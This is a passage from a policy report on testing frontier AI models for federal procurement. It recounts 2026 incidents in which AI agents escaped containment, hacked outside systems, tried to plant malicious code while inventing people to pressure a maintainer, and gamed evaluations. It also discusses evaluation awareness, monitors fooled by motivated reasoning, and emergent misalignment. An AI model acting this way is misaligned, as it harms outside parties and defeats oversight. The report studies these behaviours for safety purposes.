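*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the policy research group Federation of American Scientists, reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. The paper objects to this arrangement, which leaves no outsider with the right expertise to catch a mistake. For example, if testers gave a model poor tools and it scored below the threshold as a result, the low score would look reassuring and the model would escape designation.

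Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* contrasts the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes at least some criteria or records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine. The NSA may also have its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers, so it may not be a neutral examiner.

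The government could address the objection without publishing everything. The Federation would add outside assessors with secure facilities, leave the final decision to cleared agencies, and have NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. A second group of cleared assessors could catch a bad test, but civilian buyers still would not see the result.

### What a civilian buyer could do with the result

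The order allows the government to share its assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but doesn't mention the agencies that buy the models. A contracting officer at a benefits agency may not have the clearance to read a result, and a cleared colleague who had read it could not record it in an ordinary contract file. For example, the agency might want to give fewer permissions to a model that is good at hacking, but be unable to tell the supplier why.

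Section 2 of the order makes this gap more awkward. It directs CISA to help agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. Chambers' *White House issues new executive order as AI advances continue* describes this as an attempt to put government customers "at the front of the line". So a civilian agency could be among the first to receive one of the most capable hacking models, yet know very little about what the government's tests found.

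A short unclassified notice would fix part of the problem. It could give the version tested, the date, whether the model was above the threshold, and any precautions for users. The December statement on cryptography shows that the agencies can do this. They kept the affected systems secret but told the public that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". A contract could require the supplier to hand over such a notice, if the government agreed to write one.

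### A chat assistant and an autonomous agent

Even a full, readable result would be more useful to some buyers than to others. Suppose the benefits agency buys a chat assistant that answers staff questions about eligibility and drafts letters. A cyber test would indicate whether someone with a staff login could get serious attack code from it if its safeguards failed. The agency could mostly stop worrying about that if the score were low, and might restrict accounts and keep logs if it were high, though an attacker could often get similar help from the public version.

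The agency's more ordinary worries are that the assistant will invent an eligibility rule or reveal a claimant's details, and a cyber score doesn't measure either risk. It also doesn't cover other dangerous uses. One scenario in the Government Accountability Office's covert tests involved an explosive device, and the investigators judged the plans they assembled largely viable, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. A model that scores badly at hacking could still help with such a plan.

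The cyber result matters more for the coding agent that maintains the payment software, because that agent can act on what it knows. But a score below the threshold is only partly reassuring. The government presumably set the threshold for national dangers, such as an attack on the power grid, and an agent far below that level could still use an administrator's password without permission.

The NSA has helped to define the kind of failure that its benchmark leaves out. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains their definition of an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The definition excludes cases where the agent was following an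 attacker's hidden instructions. The examples include unauthorised financial transactions, which a payment agent could make without hacking skills.

The administration has asked for more than cyber testing when its own national-security agencies use AI. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum requiring that the AI systems these agencies adopt be designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. Cyber benchmarks don't measure any of these qualities, and the memorandum doesn't cover civilian agencies, such as those that pay out benefits.

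## Testing how models behave: the 2026 agent incidents and the UK evaluations

In summer 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Until then, the argument for putting propensity tests in federal contracts relied largely on what agents might do. There are now real cases to examine, but most happened while developers or government testers were running models with fewer protections than customers get, so they are an uncertain guide to how an agent would behave at a federal agency.

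### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing the cybersecurity capabilities of several models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI used only internally did most of this.

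*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that OpenAI agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. For the investigation, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face directly. The agents were trying to work out how to get past a hacking evaluation.

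A capability test would have given little warning of the incidents, since the agents were taking one at the time. A high hacking score is a good reason to contain a model more securely, but it doesn't indicate that the model will go outside its exercise and attack another company.

A safeguard test might have helped a little more. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the incident as unsafe. But the agents were running under reduced safeguards, so a good result for the public product would have been misleading. People also have to respond to an alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, that responders traced it to the agents' message board, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation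 could continue.

A propensity test had the best chance of finding the problem. CyberScoop reported that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, so there was something to find. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits) as of security. Still, a test of one agent working alone could easily have missed a problem that involved hundreds of agents sharing what they had learned. A federal contract that applied only to the model being sold would also not have covered an internal research model.

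Much less is public about the Medicare incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed files, including some that were not public. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed the intrusion in September, and lists it among cases of agents exceeding their limits during testing.

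If the agent acted on its own initiative, a capability test could at most have shown that it was able to get into such a site. A safeguard test that imitates malicious users would probably have found nothing, because no user needed to ask for a break-in. Testers might have caught the problem by giving the agent an ordinary research task, placing some of the figures behind a login, and watching whether it reported that it couldn't reach them. This test is nearly the same as the one with the payment agent and the administrator's password.

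### The British government's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's counterpart to CAISI, also had an incident in July, while it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where agents practise attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the live internet, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking.

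In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no evidence of real harm.

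AISI meant to measure capability and learned about propensity by accident. It had told the agents to get into a simulated network, but nobody had suggested deceiving a stranger. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed some systems as out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the task so that the agent wrongly believed there was no permitted solution. These faults can't fully explain the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

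On 21 July, a week before it discovered the incident, AISI published a finding that every model it tested had cheated at least sometimes in its cyber evaluations. AISI counts as cheating any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model takes to achieve its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports a cheating rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had therefore measured roughly the right tendency, but its agents still had open internet access a few days later. It later admitted that it had not reconsidered that access quickly enough as models improved. An agency that received a worrying propensity result would need someone with the authority to revoke the agent's permissions.

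### What a small number of runs can establish

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. With so few events the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower, and a Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

n is the number of runs (122), p is the observed rate (10/122), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%.

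This calculation assumes that the runs are comparable and independent, but AISI's were neither. The 8% average doesn't describe any of the models well. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one of its 35 runs, which leaves nine affected runs out of 43 for Mythos 5. The rate is about 3% for Sol (interval 0.5% to 14.5%) and about 21% for Mythos 5 (interval 11% to 35%). The other five models had no incidents in a combined 44 runs.

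The runs also affected one another. One agent left messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Three bad runs linked in this way are weaker evidence than three independent ones, so even the intervals for single models are probably too narrow.

A contract would more often have to cover a model that did nothing wrong in testing. If the model's true rate of misbehaviour is p, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the highest rate consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence, and it is about 7% for the 44 clean runs in AISI's incident.

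Testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. If one run fails, they need about 4,700 in total to show the same thing.

If the agency gives the payment agent 10,000 jobs a year, 200 test runs without misuse would rule out only misuse rates above 1.5%, so the agent could still borrow passwords in as many as 150 jobs a year. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about ten such jobs a year.

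Long tests make large samples expensive. In a capability test that AISI published in December, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that rate, 3,000 runs of one model in one configuration would cost about $500,000. A simulated payment job should be shorter and cheaper, but testers would need many different jobs because they would learn very little about other scenarios from 3,000 repetitions of one. A contract could more realistically require a few hundred varied runs and treat them as a search for common failures.

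### Simulated attacks by eight models

After the incident, AISI built a test that involved no real people. It used Petri, a tool in which another language model simulates the whole environment, including the websites, the people and the results of each command. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the first results, which were for OpenAI's flagship model, then unreleased. AISI gave the model a cybersecurity challenge and checked whether it would carry out supply-chain attacks on outsiders by corrupting software they were likely to install.

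GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Help Net Security reported. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers meant to block these attacks, so the figures describe what the models try to do without that protection. An agency using the commercial product should see fewer attacks succeed.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a full attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An agent that asks for permission is better than one that doesn't (Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked), but an agency that relies on these requests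 would have to make sure that a person answers them.

A larger version followed in October. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios with the help of an automated pipeline and ran eight models through them, again with classifiers off. Each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, because long-running agents work from such summaries and a summary had played a part in the July incident. The researchers also read each model's full written reasoning.

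| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not | Runs in which it concluded that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
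| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

The attack rates differ enormously between models that an agency might consider interchangeable, which is a strong reason to test behaviour before choosing one. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but apparently for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into obstacles such as being unable to create an account. With better tools, GPT-5.5 might attack more often. An agency would not learn this if its contract required testers to report only the attack rate.

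Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's working summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample with all 16 included. Yet when the researchers asked it directly about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

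Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic ran its own replay and found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from a particular point, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Two teams using different methods therefore saw the same model stand out. Their work also suggests that an agency can't save money by asking a model what it would do, because Mythos 5 would have answered well.

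In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions, such as unauthorised transactions or excessive access, in tests in realistic browsing and workplace settings. AISI found Astra worse than Sol, but the two findings could both be right, because a hard hacking challenge with a history of failure is very different from office work. The agency with the payment software should probably care more about a test like OpenAI's, though it would want somebody other than OpenAI to run it.

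### The same models in a capability test

AISI's December capability test shows how much a cyber score leaves out. It used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

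The agents in this test were told to break in, so their success doesn't show that they would do it unasked. Sol's failure also offers little reassurance, because it had attacked outsiders in about 6% of AISI's simulations and taken two unsanctioned actions on the real internet in July.

Capability seems to have some influence on attack rates. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the rates rose from GPT-5.5 to Sol to Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and they suggest that practical obstacles had held back some of the weaker models. But the later Anthropic models did not follow this pattern and had rates of 1% or less. A buyer who ranked models by their cyber scores alone could reject one that rarely attacks.

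### Models that notice the test

The main objection to propensity tests is that a model may behave well because it has noticed the test. Capability tests are less exposed to this problem, because a test-taker asked to hack a practice server usually gains little by hiding its skill. Good behaviour is much easier to fake, and it would look the same to the examiner whether it was faked or real.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a set of written rules before acting. The rules forbade covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction. Across 26 kinds of test, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

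Some of the drop in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% may reflect better recognition of tests, though nobody can say exactly how much. The models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation, and in one training run this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found evidence that awareness was a cause of the good behaviour. Models took covert actions less often when they believed they were being tested and more often when they did not.

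The 2026 work distinguishes a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated from its belief that someone is testing its alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the first can make a test overstate the danger, because a model that thinks the victims are imaginary may attack more freely than it would in real life. The second can make the test understate the danger, because the model may hold back.

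GPT-6 Astra's results have the first problem. In 89% of runs, it correctly concluded that its tool results were fabricated. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a 32% attack rate in what the model took for a game doesn't predict attacks on real people. AISI left Astra out of its replay of the July incident for this reason. Astra still broke the rules of the game, since the instructions did not allow those attacks even on simulated targets.

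The newer Anthropic models have the second problem. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, although it identified one in 45% of cases when the researchers asked afterwards. Its successors suspected a test much more often. The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 could be a real improvement, or the newer model could be better at recognizing tests. The researchers say they can't confidently attribute the fall to better alignment.

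OpenAI's own tests showed several kinds of misbehaviour dropping from high rates in GPT-5.6 to almost zero in Astra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, found this discouraging, according to the AI policy newsletter Transformer, which quotes him describing it as a sign of "whack-a-mole / papering over specific problems". If he is right, a developer could pass a fixed government test by training against that test's known failures, without any deception by the model, so testers would have to keep changing the scenarios.

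### Realistic settings, written reasoning and internal probes

One reply to the objection is to make the test harder to recognise. AISI did this by building its replay from a real transcript, and an agency has an advantage in doing this because it owns years of genuine records. A tester could copy the payment system and give the agent the logs and error from a job that failed last spring. AISI has also developed a "continuation" test, in which testers give a model a record where someone has already begun to sabotage safety research and watch whether the model continues the sabotage. In a version for the payment agent, the log might show that an earlier session had used the administrator's password.

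The most convincing test environment is the real world, but access to the real internet allowed AISI's agents to bother real people. If testers simulate the internet instead, a capable model can look for inconsistencies, as Astra did with great success. Scenarios based on past incidents are also designed to find failures that someone has already seen. According to Help Net Security, AISI called the detection of novel failures "an urgent and open technical question".

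Testers can also read the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they act. This reasoning may reveal a suspicion of being tested or a plan to do something the model shouldn't. AISI could not have analysed the July incident without it. But only 11% to 57% of the replayed attacks, depending on the model, included any explicit thought about harm to real people, so a tester who looked only for such thoughts would have missed many attacks.

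The reasoning can also be misleading. Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded that the maintainer was simulated, based on evidence that did not support that conclusion. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found were in favor of going ahead. They call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it can fool a monitor, because an attack looks acceptable if everyone involved is simulated. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's offline monitor would probably not have raised an alarm.

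AISI had access to the models' full reasoning, but developers often give customers only a summary. If a testing condition doesn't cover access to the full reasoning, the government might get only the summary.

Internal probes let testers examine a model without relying on what it writes. A probe is a small program that researchers train to recognise a pattern in the numbers inside a model as it works, such as one that appears when the model treats its situation as a test. If the pattern is present, testers can discount any good behaviour they see. They can also try to suppress the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write code in one style during tests and in another when deployed. They got the deployment style to appear during a test by altering the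 model's internal activity.

Those researchers knew what the hidden behaviour was because they had put it there. With a commercial model nobody knows the right answer, so it is hard to tell whether a probe has found awareness of testing or something that tends to accompany it, such as artificial-looking text. Suppressing the pattern may also damage the model in other ways, causing mistakes it would never make in use. Probes also need access to a model's internals, which developers guard more closely than anything else, so a contract is less likely to secure this method than any of the others available.

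None of these methods makes a clean result fully trustworthy. A bad result is more useful. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation, because some models claim to be in a simulation when they are doing real work. A model that misbehaves because it thinks it is in a simulation could therefore do the same in an agency. A sensible contract condition would use propensity tests to find faults, but would not treat a pass as proof that there are none.

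### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests of this kind, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision to the behaviour that AISI had observed in the earlier Astra. OpenAI evidently found the test results clear enough to justify shelving the release, despite the problems of interpretation.

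This is limited evidence, because OpenAI ran the tests itself, chose its own standard and could have changed its mind without telling anyone. It had also released GPT-6 Astra in early September, after AISI had tested the model and found that it attacked outsiders in simulation. The newsletter Transformer cited the test as a reason for doubt in its article on the launch, but AISI didn't publish its own account until 28 September. OpenAI had safeguards designed to block such attacks, so the release may have been defensible. Still, a federal buyer shouldn't have to rely on a newsletter or wait weeks for the tester's account. A testing condition could require the developer or the government to give the buyer the full results before the sale.

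### Whether bad propensities are "demonstrable risks"

Commerce told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and a supplier might argue that a propensity is too speculative to count. The supplier would have some evidence, since AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and its incident involved an open connection, disabled classifiers and a faulty task. AISI also warned that it had seen only a few events and couldn't yet estimate how likely they were elsewhere.

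Governments have tested for some tendencies that worry researchers and not found them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case. Two of the Claude models frequently refused to take part in such research, which is inconvenient but is not covert sabotage.

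But the supplier's argument is weak for the narrower tendency to exceed an assigned task. Hugging Face and the Australian government suffered real intrusions that nobody had ordered. Testing conditions gave the agents the opportunity, but customers create similar opportunities when they give an agent broad permissions and a job that keeps failing. A drafter could reasonably treat unauthorised action as a demonstrated risk and leave long-term scheming, for which the evidence is much weaker, to researchers. Waiting for a disaster in ordinary commercial use before requiring tests would set a higher standard than CAISI applies to chemical weapons, where a model's ability to help is enough to justify a test.

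### Whether "behaviour" could come to mean political viewpoint

Another worry is that officials might use a behaviour test to examine a model's politics, since its answers about immigration or a president are also behaviour. The federal government has already shown interest in models' political output. CAISI has measured how often Chinese models repeat Communist Party narratives, the Defense Department demands "unbiased" AI, and GSA's new clause reserves a right to assess models for bias. A supplier that agreed to testing of "model behaviour" could later have to defend its chatbot's answers to political questions.

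Drafters can reduce this risk by defining the conduct they mean. AISI's definition of cheating, which covers out-of-scope or prohibited actions taken to achieve a task, is a good start. But an agency could exploit it by prohibiting "ideological" answers in the model's instructions and then counting any answer it disliked as a violation. A tighter definition would cover only actions that go beyond the agent's permissions, such as opening a database or contacting an outsider, and false reports about the agent's own work. The rule on false reports would cover the coding agent that deletes failing checks and announces success. Neither part of the definition would cover a controversial opinion about tax policy.

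A definition can't stop an administration from testing for political viewpoint under another clause, and GSA's clause may already allow it. Outsiders also couldn't easily tell if testers went beyond the definition, now that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. The contract could therefore entitle the supplier to see the categories of test and the reasons for a bad result, while keeping the exact scenarios secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. But leaving out propensity tests would do little to protect suppliers from political tests, because the government has already written political tests into its contracts without including propensity tests.

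## Versions fine-tuned for agencies

CAISI and AISI have mostly tested models that were already available to the public or soon would be. An agency may instead run a version that the developer fine-tuned for government work or that the agency trained further on its own records.

### Government versions since 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of custom models for US national-security customers. The company says they are better than its ordinary models at handling intelligence documents, foreign dialects and cybersecurity data, and that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Wanting fewer refusals is sensible, because intelligence analysts read secret documents all day, and a commercial model may refuse to summarise one that looks like a leak.

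Anthropic also says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. The announcement gives no results and doesn't explain how the company reduced the refusals. Anthropic probably used fine-tuning, since much of a model's caution is in its weights. A test of the ordinary Claude can't show whether the change affected only how the model handles classified documents or also made it more likely to write malware.

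The Defense Department's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI also provided for custom work. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) quotes their shared aim of "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for uses such as intelligence analysis. Anthropic planned to build prototypes on the department's data, according to Built In's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes "government-tuned" frontier models on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. By the time of that article, the department had moved about 90% of its classified systems off Anthropic's models.

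The department also wanted a version of OpenAI's technology that rarely refused requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published a contract document with a clause on "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the signed contract doesn't include it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, so the public can't be certain whether the department got the clause. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract, so outsiders can't tell whether it provides for testing the military version.

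Future military versions may be trained on classified data. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relayed a report that companies would train these versions on material such as surveillance reports, in accredited data centres. Until then, models could read classified documents but had not been trained on them.

### Changed weights, prompts, tools and hosting

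Some government products are commercial models hosted on a different platform. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5.1, then its latest frontier model, available to agencies that need FedRAMP High, a demanding federal security standard for cloud services. If only the hosting changed, the results of capability tests on the commercial model should still apply, and so should the results of safeguard tests if the filters are the same.

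Reports that a company has dropped its restrictions are harder to interpret. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, OpenAI lifted many of its usual restrictions for GenAI.mil and kept some safeguards. A restriction can be a line in a usage policy, an instruction in the system prompt, a filter, or a behaviour trained into the weights. Deleting a line from the policy doesn't change the model's answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026) reports that the Pentagon would probably need Anthropic's engineers to customise Claude for military use, because Claude is trained to avoid potentially harmful actions.

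A government version can also be less dangerous than the commercial one because it has fewer tools. An official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil did not let staff build agents or connect the model to their inboxes. Testing the commercial product with all its tools would overstate what this version could do, at least until someone turned those tools on.

An agency can't reliably tell from a model's answers which layer has changed, so its contract should require the supplier to disclose this. A simple way to check the weights is to compare cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. If CAISI's copy and the agency's copy have the same hash, they are almost certainly the same model. Differing hashes are less conclusive, because compressing a model to run on other hardware also changes the hash. When the supplier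 hosts the model, the agency has to trust the supplier to report the hash honestly.

### Refusals lost in ordinary fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are harmless. The models it tested are long out of date, but researchers have since seen the effect elsewhere. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), training on harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks against audio models from single digits to as much as 87%. The researchers selected those recordings with a proximity filter, so a random set would presumably do less damage.

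An agency that checks only whether the fine-tuned version does its job better could miss a loss of safety. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark whose quality measures seem designed for image generators, found that harmful output could return after harmless fine-tuning while quality held steady or improved.

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) describes the closest match to an agency's project. Paramkusham fine-tuned three small models on ordinary health, legal and financial material, such as medical exam questions and contract clauses, then gave them 200 harmful requests. After fine-tuning, the safety-trained models failed to refuse 3.3 percentage points more of the requests on average. The largest increase was 10.3 points, for Google's Gemma-2 2B after the health training. Gemma also became less accurate on a test of common misconceptions after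 the health and financial training, while Meta's Llama 3.2 1B became slightly more accurate after the legal and financial training.

Mixing safety examples into the training data, an obvious remedy, made Paramkusham's models fail to refuse 9.6 percentage points more often on average. He also found that an apparent collapse in Llama's safety was a scoring error. His program searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and missed them when the model used curly apostrophes. An agency running its own quick test could easily make a similar mistake. His models were far smaller than frontier models, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

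### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals does more of what malicious users ask. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly even towards people who have asked for nothing harmful.

Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The new version wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original, according to Nature Asia. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it answered that AI should enslave humanity. Nature Asia also reports the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

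In Betley's controls, models trained on secure code stayed aligned, and so did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer-security class. Insecure code was therefore not enough by itself to cause misalignment, and the apparent deception of an unsuspecting user seems to have mattered.

The team also trained a model on data where the insecure code appeared only after a trigger phrase. It misbehaved broadly only when the phrase was present. In other tests, questions formatted like the training data drew more misaligned answers, so an agency should ask some of its test questions in the format of its own files. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that an affected model can still refuse direct harmful requests, so a standard safeguard test could also miss the problem.

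Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended this finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, the subtly wrong ones slightly more, while the correct answers caused none. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

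The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a score for each answer instead of an example to copy. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for wrong advice and saw misalignment spread. Other researchers have since found emergent misalignment in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips.

### Explanations and remedies

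Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after the training using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was more active after the training. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned copies reduced misalignment. The narrow training seems to bring out a bad character the model had already learned from its original data.

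*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time. A search of a million web documents for likely origins found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Misalignment also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) partly predicted a fine-tuned model's score on a question from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. If this holds for commercial models, testers could use the same method to choose questions for an agency's version.

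Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 harmless training examples to suppress the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. They could also sometimes detect a problem from the toxic-persona feature before it appeared in the model's answers, so a developer could use the feature as an early warning. Other researchers try to prevent the damage by penalising the model during training for drifting too far from its original answers. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) proposes a penalty that adapts as training proceeds. An agency would still need to test a repaired model, because bad behaviour tied to a trigger or a particular format might remain.

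### How closely agency training resembles the experiments

Agencies don't deliberately train their models to give bad advice. Wang and colleagues also found that natural human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. An agency that fine-tunes a sound model on decent records is therefore unlikely to make it broadly misaligned, and more likely to make it refuse somewhat less often.

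But even decent records contain mistakes. A benefits archive will include confident letters refusing money to people who were entitled to it, and these somewhat resemble the subtly wrong advice in the experiments. Wang and colleagues found that the degree of misalignment depended on the fraction of incorrect examples. The agency can remove decisions that were reversed on appeal, but it can't easily find the wrong ones that nobody appealed.

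Reinforcement learning could cause a problem that is much more worrying in payment software than a stray remark about enslaving humanity. If the agency rewards its payment agent for each job that passes the automated checks, the agent may learn to tamper with the checks. Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat for reward on real coding tasks. They found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

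### Who could test an agency's version

GSA runs USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try and compare AI tools. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes the March 2026 agreement under which CAISI helps develop evaluation methods for the platform. These methods cover performance, security and functionality in real work. CAISI and GSA also plan guidelines for assessments before deployment and tools for agencies to measure performance afterwards.

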